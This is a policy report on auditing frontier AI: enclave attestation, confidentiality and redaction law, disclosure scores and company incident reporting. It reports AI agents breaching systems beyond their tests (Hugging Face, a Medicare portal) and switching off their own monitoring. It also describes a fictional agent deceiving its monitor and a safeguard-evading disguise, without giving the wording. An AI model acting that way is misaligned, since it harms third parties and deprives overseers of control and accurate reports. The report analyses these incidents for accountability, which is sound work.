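Larkfield, the fictional developer, releases its model on 16 May 2028. The example follows the design in *Attestable Audits* but adds instructions, tools and safeguards to the model weights and code which that design covers.

In April, Larkfield loads its model into an enclave and the auditor loads her test. The enclave runs the test and signs a record with the score and the hash of each component. Larkfield posts the record in a public log that nobody can alter afterwards. The auditor checks the signature, the random number she supplied and the hashes of the enclave's own software.

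After the release, Larkfield serves customers from enclaves too. Each enclave fetches the April record when it starts, hashes the weights it has loaded, and shuts down if the hash does not match the record. It also attaches a signed statement to every answer with the hashes of the components that produced the answer.

In June, the auditor sends 300 requests at random times from ordinary customer accounts that Larkfield can't recognise as hers. For 294 of them, every hash matches the April record. The other six look like this:

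| Component | Hash in the April record | Hash attached to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e…a9 | 7c1e…a9 |
| Standing instructions | 04bd…3f | 04bd…3f |
| Tools | e26a…71 | e26a…71 |
| Safeguard settings | 91f0…c8 | 5d33…0b |

All six came from an account registered to a security firm. The auditor asks for that customer's configuration and the approval for it, and learns that Larkfield switched off one filter for security firms on 2 June. The weights are the ones she tested, but her findings about the safeguards do not apply to security firms. She can test the new settings or exclude these customers from her conclusion.

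If all 300 answers had matched, she could use the bound for 300 clean runs to say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of answers came from anything other than the tested system. That would cover only the routes she sampled. If another company hosts the model, she needs its cooperation to run the same check.

Larkfield might also have compressed the weights before release. Every weight hash would then differ, and the mismatch wouldn't show whether the change mattered. Schnabl and colleagues let an enclave compress the large model and certify that the small one came from it. They would then accept an audit of the small model as a valid approximation for the large one. But the certificate proves only where the small model came from, and their scores suggest that the two can behave differently, so an auditor should test the version that customers use.

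### What the pilots achieved

No published trial has carried out this whole procedure on a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with the compressed Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-word answer takes about six minutes. An ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second.

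By the prices in the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 with a GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost more mainly because Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs. The researchers expect the overhead to fall to perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves. Trask and colleagues are more optimistic, citing an Nvidia figure of under 5%. Neither group measured the overhead on anything close to the largest models.

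OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested GPU enclaves in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving what would run, even though everyone was on the same call. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial did not meet the central goal, because neither side had a real secret to protect.

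The 2026 pilots did involve real secrets. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, tested the model with questions that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights.

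Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or the other participants, openly describe the weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was too difficult to replace with open-source code, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hashes. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, so Google owned the model, provided the cloud service and took part in the verification. This weakens the argument that cheating would take two separate companies.

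The pilots are good evidence that two organisations can keep secrets from each other during a test. But the paper reports no scores from the tests, and it describes no step that compares the model in the enclave with the one Google's customers use.

Model size is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 H100s. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private testing and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

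### Bad tests and undeclared models

An enclave can prove that a model scored 100% on a test, even if the test was only ten easy questions. An expert still has to read the questions, in confidence if necessary, and judge whether the score is meaningful.

Certification does not prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one frontier lab had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. Each version could have had a valid hash and a truthful attestation. A public log would reveal this selection only if the lab had to enter every attempt before it knew the score.

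No hash or attestation can reveal a model that the company never submitted. The best available way to detect one is to account for all the company's computing. Suppose Larkfield owns 20,000 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs used 12.9 million and the chips were idle for 0.9 million, 0.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of California's threshold. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but enough to give an existing one a good deal of further training or to run thousands of agents for weeks.

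The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows about every chip. Larkfield could rent more chips from a cloud company under a subsidiary's name, and they would not appear in Larkfield's own records. The auditor would need the cloud company's customer and billing records to find them.

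## How is commercial confidentiality protected without defeating oversight?

Cloud companies have good reasons to keep their customers' billing records private, and so do developers with parts of their safety reports. Auditors and officials can read such material without it being published. The hard part is deciding how much each reader should see, because the developer usually makes that decision and sometimes has something to hide.

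### Four reasons for secrecy

Developers withhold material to protect trade secrets, security, personal data or national security. These reasons apply to different parts of a report and expire at different times.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. In a safety report, that could include the model's design, the mix of training data and the amount of computing power used to train it. The protection ends once rivals work out the same information themselves. The bare fact that a model failed a safety test fits the definition poorly, since a rival couldn't use it to build anything, but a company's lawyers might still argue that disclosing it would help competitors win customers.

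Security covers both weaknesses in the company's defences and information that could help someone hurt the public, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A software flaw becomes much less sensitive once the company fixes it, but the virus instructions may stay dangerous for decades.

Personal data includes the names of junior employees and the customer conversations that appear in logs. A company can usually protect these employees and customers by removing identifying details, so privacy rarely justifies omitting a whole finding.

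National security covers information such as secret test questions from a government laboratory. An American developer cannot classify its own safety report. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* explains that officials may classify only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. California and Illinois nevertheless let a developer decide for itself what to redact from its published documents on national security grounds.

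A vague claim of confidentiality is hard to dispute. When a minister cited "commercial and security sensitivities" for not discussing models under test, MPs could not tell which reason applied to which model. None of the laws described here lets a developer withhold information because it is embarrassing, but a developer that blacks out a page as "confidential" might be hiding a missed deadline or an admission that a plaintiff could use in court, rather than instructions for making a virus.

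To limit its legal exposure, a company can ask its lawyers to investigate an incident and then withhold their findings as confidential legal advice. But a lawyer's review doesn't turn logs and dates into legal advice, so an auditor who meets this claim should ask for the underlying records.

### Committees in London and Washington

A House of Commons committee decides what to publish. A company can send it a public submission with an annex and ask the committee to keep the annex private. The committee will often agree but doesn't have to. It can also question witnesses in private and publish a transcript later with passages removed.

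MPs can use what they learn this way to shape their conclusions, but the public may never know that an annex exists. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a separate body of parliamentarians that handles classified material, must say in its reports when it has left out material that the Prime Minister considered harmful to the intelligence agencies. Select committees could similarly list each private annex with its title and the reason it is private.

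A company that gives evidence in confidence relies on the MPs' discretion. An MP who leaks a private paper breaks the House's rules and can be suspended, but the company cannot sue. Kennon (2018), who was the Commons' Clerk of Committees until 2016, explains in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* that British courts will not question proceedings in Parliament, including a committee's formal decision to publish evidence. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse to put a dangerous method in an annex and offer to show it to a specialist at AISI instead.

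In the United States, trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing to give documents to a congressional committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts have held that neither agencies nor private parties may withhold documents from Congress because a law restricts their public disclosure, since giving a document to a committee is not publishing it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal companies' secrets without authority, but nothing in its legislative history suggests that Congress meant it to apply to itself. Committees don't consider themselves bound by attorney-client privilege either, though they often respect it. In practice, committees negotiate, and may accept redactions or read documents on the holder's premises.

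A committee can also bypass the company and request its information from a federal agency that holds it. Most agencies must keep companies' secrets from the public, but *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (Baugh, Cooke and Heller, 2022) warns corporate clients that these rules often contain an exception for Congress. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from public requests, but an agency can't use that exemption to refuse Congress. The Justice Department interprets "Congress" here to cover requests from a committee's chair, but not those from individual members.

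In 1976 a federal appeals court held in *Ashland Oil Inc v. Federal Trade Commission* (published on OpenJurist) that the commission could give trade secrets to Congress unless someone showed that Congress would make them public. In 1978 the same court ruled on a Senate subcommittee's request for data that Exxon and two other oil companies had given the commission in 1975. The data covered their uranium holdings, including the projected yields of individual mines. The parties did not dispute Congress's right of access to such information, "including trade secrets", according to the ruling's text on Justia, but Exxon wanted an enforceable promise of confidentiality. The court refused to require one, on the assumption that committees would behave responsibly.

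A committee chair could therefore probably obtain developers' test results from CAISI, even if CAISI had promised the companies confidentiality. Some agencies must warn a company about such a request, so the company has time to negotiate, but it generally has no right to block the disclosure.

Members of the minority have a narrower route under a federal statute that lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or any five of the Senate's homeland security committee, request information from agencies. As Baugh and colleagues recount, House Democrats used it to get the Trump Organization's financial papers about a Washington hotel. But the Supreme Court later vacated the ruling that had let such members sue, so it is unclear whether they could force an unwilling agency to comply.

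### What regulators must keep private

The final text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The last ground would cover personal data. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval to redact, but it must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years.

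Documents that go only to officials are even more secret. California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law. The state constitution requires legislators to justify limits on public access. They said these documents "may contain information" that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and did not mention trade secrets. Yet the exemption never expires and covers whole reports, including harmless parts such as the date, whereas a narrower rule would have exempted only the dangerous passages.

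Illinois allows redactions on the same grounds, even in the audit reports that state officials receive. The company must keep the full audit report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. If the state obtains the auditor's notes and working papers, they are exempt from public records requests.

Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, officials must protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it when they no longer need it. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci (2025) argues that Article 78 lets companies obstruct regulators merely by asserting confidentiality, and that the act fails to distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to an official who must keep it confidential.

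This criticism is probably too strong for frontier models. Article 78 mainly governs how officials handle information, and the Commission still has its powers under Article 91. Gauci's stronger objection is that the act has no procedure or deadline for settling disputes about secrecy. A company could argue for months over whether a request was "strictly necessary".

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a regulator or a court, rather than the company, must weigh a claim of trade secrecy against a person's right to an explanation, case by case. The case involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected. The ruling concerned data protection law, so it doesn't settle how the AI Act works, but a developer that told the AI Office only that information was secret would be in a weak position.

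Members of the public can request documents from public bodies in Britain and the EU. Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to AISI. Officials can withhold trade secrets or commercially damaging information only if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure. They have more freedom to withhold information that a company gave them in confidence, which is probably most of what AISI holds. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld text, and then to a tribunal. The European Commission can refuse to release documents that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

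### What auditors and evaluators sign

An auditor normally signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. It specifies what material is confidential, who may read it and how they must store it, and requires them to return or destroy it. The Illinois act explicitly allows such terms. They are reasonable because an auditor who visits several developers could otherwise carry one company's methods to another.

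The agreement also usually lets the company read the auditor's text before publication, so that it can catch confidential information or factual errors. This review becomes a problem if the company can use it to change a conclusion or to delay publication until interest has faded. METR's work for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo's terms with OpenAI, show how much these rights can vary.

A good agreement would limit the review to secrets and factual errors and set a deadline, perhaps ten business days, after which the auditor may publish. It would also give the auditor the right, which Apollo has, to explain how any cuts affect her conclusions.

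The auditor's contract should also let her speak to the authorities. The Illinois act protects certain employees who tell the state about dangers, but not outside auditors. Federal law shields a person from trade secret liability if she reveals a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That would not cover a decision that was dangerous but legal, and the company might still sue for breach of contract. A clause permitting confidential reports to the attorney general would remove the doubt.

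### The Six4Three case

In 2018, a Commons committee published Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. They came from Ted Kramer's software company, Six4Three, which had obtained them by suing Facebook over access to data about users' friends.

The committee ordered Kramer to hand over the documents on 19 November. The next day, the Californian court asked for written arguments and paused the submission of unredacted copies, according to the order's title, as quoted in Six4Three's *Plaintiff's Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018). On 21 November the committee reported Kramer to the House for failing to comply, according to the list of publications in UK Parliament's *Disinformation and 'fake news'*. Kramer then handed over the documents.

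Accounts differ on how much pressure Kramer was under. BuzzFeed News reported a court filing in which Kramer said his lawyers had repeatedly refused, citing the Californian restrictions, before the serjeant at arms delivered a second order. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the serjeant escorted him to the Commons, where he faced a possible fine or imprisonment. Kennon thought it "inconceivable" that any official would have had permission to make such a threat, because the House had stopped fining people long ago and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. Kennon was writing within days of the event and reasoning from normal practice, while Kramer had to persuade a Californian judge that he'd had no choice.

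At a hearing on 30 November, the judge told Kramer and his lawyers that what had happened was "unconscionable", Fortune (2018) reported. He did not hold Six4Three in contempt that day, but said he might do so later.

On 5 December the committee published 250 pages of selected documents. According to Press Gazette, they included details of how Facebook had given some companies access to data on users' friends despite changes in 2015 that were supposed to end the practice. bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove* (2018) reports Facebook's reply that the emails were out of context. The complaint had some merit because all the documents came from Facebook's opponent in a lawsuit. But Mark Zuckerberg had declined repeated invitations to supply the context himself. The committee published more of the documents with its final report in February 2019.

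The case shows that a foreign court's secrecy order does not bind a Commons committee, and that nobody in Britain can stop the committee from publishing what it obtains. If an engineer at an American AI developer visited London with access to test logs, a committee could try to obtain the logs in the same way. Companies have probably noticed this, and can limit what their staff can open while travelling.

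This case does not show that Parliament can reach a company abroad, because the committee depended on Kramer being in London and able to open the documents there. It also does not show that the committee could have punished him if he had kept refusing. The committee couldn't protect him from the court in his own country, and it might not have been able to act at all if the lawsuit had been in England, because the House has a rule against interfering in active British cases.

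Kennon doubted that it was a good precedent and feared that the episode would weaken the case for Parliament's powers in the long term. A more immediate problem for AI is that a developer deciding whether to send a committee a confidential annex can point to 2018 as evidence that MPs may publish a secret if they think the public should know it. Publishing old emails about business deals also carried much less risk than publishing a log that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards would.

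### One report in three versions

Larkfield, the fictional developer, prepares three versions of its safety report for the model it releases on 16 May 2028: a full version for the auditor, a restricted version for the regulator or a committee, and a redacted version for the public. None of the laws described above requires this arrangement. EU law comes closest, since the AI Office receives a nearly complete Model Report that the public doesn't see.

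Four items in the report need different treatment. The first is a test score showing that the model's safeguards blocked 297 of 300 dangerous requests. The second is a dangerous method, a disguise that the other three requests all used and that worked every time. The third is a detail of the model's design. The fourth is an unresolved failure in Larkfield's monitoring system, which missed 25 of 200 false status reports that its agents sent in a test.

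| Item | Full version for the auditor | Restricted version for the regulator or committee | Redacted version for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 297 of 300, with every transcript | 297 of 300, with the test conditions and results for each type of request | 297 of 300, with a note that all three failures used one disguise |
| Dangerous method | The exact wording and the model's answers, on Larkfield's premises | The kind of disguise, the skill it requires and progress on a repair | That a method exists, that it worked in three attempts out of three, and whether Larkfield has repaired the weakness |
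| Model-design detail | The complete technical description | Only what a safety conclusion depends on | A marked gap with the reason "trade secret" and a date for review |
| Unresolved failure | 25 of 200 missed, with logs and staff discussions | 25 of 200 missed, the cause, temporary precautions and a repair deadline | 25 of 200 missed, the uses affected and the repair deadline, without instructions for evading the monitor |

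All three versions give the same test score and failure rate. A reader of the public version does not see the recipe or the design but can still judge how safe the model is. A regulator with qualified staff should be able to read the full version on Larkfield's premises if the restricted version raises doubts.

Larkfield would most like to cut the item on the unresolved failure. It could argue that publication would help attackers, which is true of the monitor's exact blind spots, but the failure rate would help them very little. Customers and legislators can learn a good deal from that rate, especially in September, when one of Larkfield's agents deceives its monitor in just this way.

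### Can the safeguards stop excessive redaction?

Suppose Larkfield removes everything about the disguise from the public version, citing security. Readers would then see only that the safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, but anyone who knows the disguise would succeed much more than 1% of the time. The disguise worked in all three attempts. That is too few to show that it always works, but if its true success rate were below about 37%, three successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The redaction therefore changes the conclusion a careful reader would draw, which is a good general test of whether a redaction has gone too far.

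California's rule that companies state their reasons for cuts would not expose the problem. Larkfield could write "security detail removed to prevent misuse", which is accurate but tells readers almost nothing. It would be more useful for Larkfield to disclose that the missing sentence describes a weakness in the safeguards that makes the score look worse. The law could require companies to state whether each passage they cut is unfavourable to them.

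Keeping the full text helps later investigators. Californian law would require Larkfield to keep the sentence until May 2033, and Larkfield could publish a hash of the complete report on release day so that it could later prove it had not rewritten the report. But somebody with legal power must still ask for the text. If the weakness caused a disaster in 2034, Larkfield might already have lawfully deleted the evidence. Illinois's rule for audit reports is better because it ties retention to the life of the model.

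An auditor would catch the problem most directly by giving an opinion on the redactions, as METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report, because she has read both versions. Illinois may implicitly require this, because its auditors check compliance with the section of the act that says redactions must be necessary. An auditor could therefore assess the redactions in Larkfield's published safety documents. She could not assess those in her own audit report, because Larkfield redacts it after she delivers it, but the next year's auditor could.

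Time limits can prevent a company from using delay to keep material from a regulator. Gauci proposes giving the company 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy to the regulator, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. Redactions can also carry an expiry date, though a developer's redactions under SB 53 have none. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker 90 days to repair it before they publish. By that standard, Larkfield could keep the existence of the disguise out of the public version until 14 August, then disclose it without the wording. Even classified American documents must carry a declassification date, according to the Congressional Research Service, although officials can extend it.

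Finally, someone needs the right to challenge a redaction and have it reviewed by a person who can read the missing text. A reader in California has no such right. The attorney general could sue Larkfield if the redaction made its report materially misleading, but he would first have to suspect that something was missing. A legislature could let anyone object to a specific redacted passage and have a judge or an independent official read it in private. Rivals might use this process to try to learn secrets, so the reviewer should release no more than the objection justifies.

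Giving reasons for redactions and keeping the unredacted text takes little effort, but both measures leave the company to judge its own redactions. The auditor's opinion and the right of challenge involve someone outside the company, and would probably do more good.

### The companies' case and the case for publication

Companies are right that a safety report can contain valuable information. A rival that learned how a developer had trained its model could save months of expensive work. Each extra copy of the report also gives thieves another chance to steal it, and a legislature's computers may be easier to break into than a frontier developer's. A company can't recover a secret once it is out, and the Exxon ruling and the Six4Three case show that the courts may not help.

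They also argue that people write more candidly when they expect few readers. An engineer may describe a failure more vaguely in a public report than in a private one. Companies give AISI and CAISI access voluntarily, so a company that fears publication can share less. Baugh and colleagues observe that this worry gives agencies their own reason to limit what they pass to Congress.

One reason to publish reports is that a regulator with a small staff may miss an error that an academic or a competitor would quickly spot. Officials may also stay quiet about a bad result for political reasons. Customers need to know about a weakness before they rely on a model, and people who never chose to use it may still bear the risk. Confidential reporting helps them only if the official who reads the report acts on it.

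Companies have the better argument for keeping design details and dangerous methods confidential, since few members of the public could use them for anything good, but a much weaker one for withholding test scores, failure rates and missed deadlines. If publishing that information would make a company less candid with officials, that is a reason to give officials a legal right to the full report.

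## How complete and prompt has company reporting been?

Researchers have scored developers' disclosures since 2023, mostly by checking what each company publishes. A few of the 2026 incidents also let researchers check how promptly companies report, because the public knows both when something went wrong and when the company told someone.

### Scores for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the study, scores 13 companies out of 100, using 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their main models and how people use them. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and only slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

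Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the index's indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepare their own transparency reports for the researchers also score considerably higher, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company puts into reporting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

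Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Ten concern information sharing. The panel bases its grades on public material and companies' survey answers. The comparison below uses the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which 4.0 is likewise an A and 2.0 a C.

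| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) | B- |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) | D |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D |
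| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | D- |

OpenAI got a C+ in the edition between these two, and its latest score is only 0.02 short of another C+, so the drop means little. xAI's fall is too large to dismiss. The companies scored best on information sharing and worst on "existential safety", where none scored above a D+.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that publishes a weaker commitment may still get a good mark for sharing information.

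*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to compare 16 companies' public disclosures with eight commitments they made to the White House, on subjects such as security and testing before release. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

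A company that scores zero there may still guard its weights well but not disclose how. The study has no earlier edition to compare with. The promises also covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company that never took the lead could argue that it had promised very little.

These studies mostly measure what companies publish, so a false test result would usually earn the same credit as a true one. The panel gave OpenAI its B- for information sharing in July 2026, two weeks after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. The panel couldn't take the incident into account because OpenAI itself did not find out until August. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

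A score also reflects a company's documents on one date, so it will not show if the company later rewrites its safety framework without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures these undisclosed changes to developers' frameworks.

A legal duty to publish does not guarantee detail either. AB 2013, another Californian law, has required companies since January 2026 to describe the data they train on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each posted a document. OpenAI's was short and included the line "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement covering all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube. An index based only on whether companies had published a summary would give both of them credit.

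### SB 53 in its first year

Outsiders can judge compliance with only part of SB 53, because the state keeps incident reports and summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models confidential. No missing or late filing has become public, but this is weak evidence that developers filed everything on time, because only the Office of Emergency Services would know if they hadn't.

In 2025 ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The prediction has been about right so far. The known allegations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what OpenAI publishes with the commitments in its frameworks.

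The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

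OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. The public therefore received the clarification at the same time as the model it exempted. OpenAI also has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for autonomous work. An auditor could look for evidence that OpenAI had interpreted its rule this way before it needed to. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

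The second dispute began in September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (Capital, 2026), a Romanian account of the same story, gives the details. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would rate every new model from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

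OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation. But the Midas Project notes that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

This allegation is easier to check than the first because anyone can look for the ratings in the system cards. OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them there, and the attorney general could ask to see them. If he proved one violation for each release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

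On 16 November Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims, neither of which is brought under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the claim under it could in principle rest on a breach of another statute. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each loss of control that OpenAI has admitted, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. The state's requests for a court order and for OpenAI's profits from the conduct could cost the company far more.

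The complaint also says OpenAI answered the subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, in a passage reported by CyberScoop and quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Despite its subpoena power, Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

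OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson lists the reports the company has published and says it will keep sharing information with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Both sides' descriptions may be accurate, because a company can publish a lot and still leave particular questions unanswered. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

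### When did companies find out, and when did they tell anyone?

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but only a handful of these incidents have public dates. The company has notified more than 100 organisations, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It is also looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents, according to an Axios figure cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Most of these may turn out to be harmless.

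Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) mentioned a fourth incident.

| Incident | Event | Company found out | Notice to those affected or to government | Public disclosure | First detected by |
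|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | Late September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown, but the victim already knew | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent breaches New South Wales government | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | OpenAI |
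| OpenAI's internal agents switch off monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Early October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April, days unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By about 9 September | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

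The last two rows do not show whether Google or Meta had incidents. Coverage of the lawsuit and the Australian hearing gives no date for any breach by either company's models, although Google executives attended the hearing.

Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems five days after it began. The company said it had detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own", according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible and at first suspected another major AI lab, according to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026). By the dates in OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its own agents were probably behind it, and disclosed this a day later.

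The public learned of the earliest of Anthropic's first three breaches between 91 and 120 days after it happened. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic discovered the breach, so they cannot tell how long the company knew about it before the public did.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, while an unreleased OpenAI model was searching for answers during a test, one of its agents got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and read non-public data. The agent also added files to a government server, Mother Jones reports.

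Nobody noticed the breach for weeks, until OpenAI found it in August while reviewing its training records because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a publicly listed address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. By then it had known about the breach for between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September, about 14 weeks after the breach, and said he was deeply disappointed at the delay. OpenAI apologised on 28 September.

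The joint select committee on AI, with 12 members from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

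Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to those affected. The second, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports, was that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, so nobody called a minister.

The second reason is believable and explains the generic inbox. The first is harder to accept, because a few weeks earlier OpenAI had disclosed another incident before it had all the facts. In a post of 21 July, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, it wrote that it was sharing "preliminary findings" about the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already announced that attack, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare breach. Two cases can't establish a pattern,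 but they suggest that OpenAI moved faster when someone else had already made the incident public.
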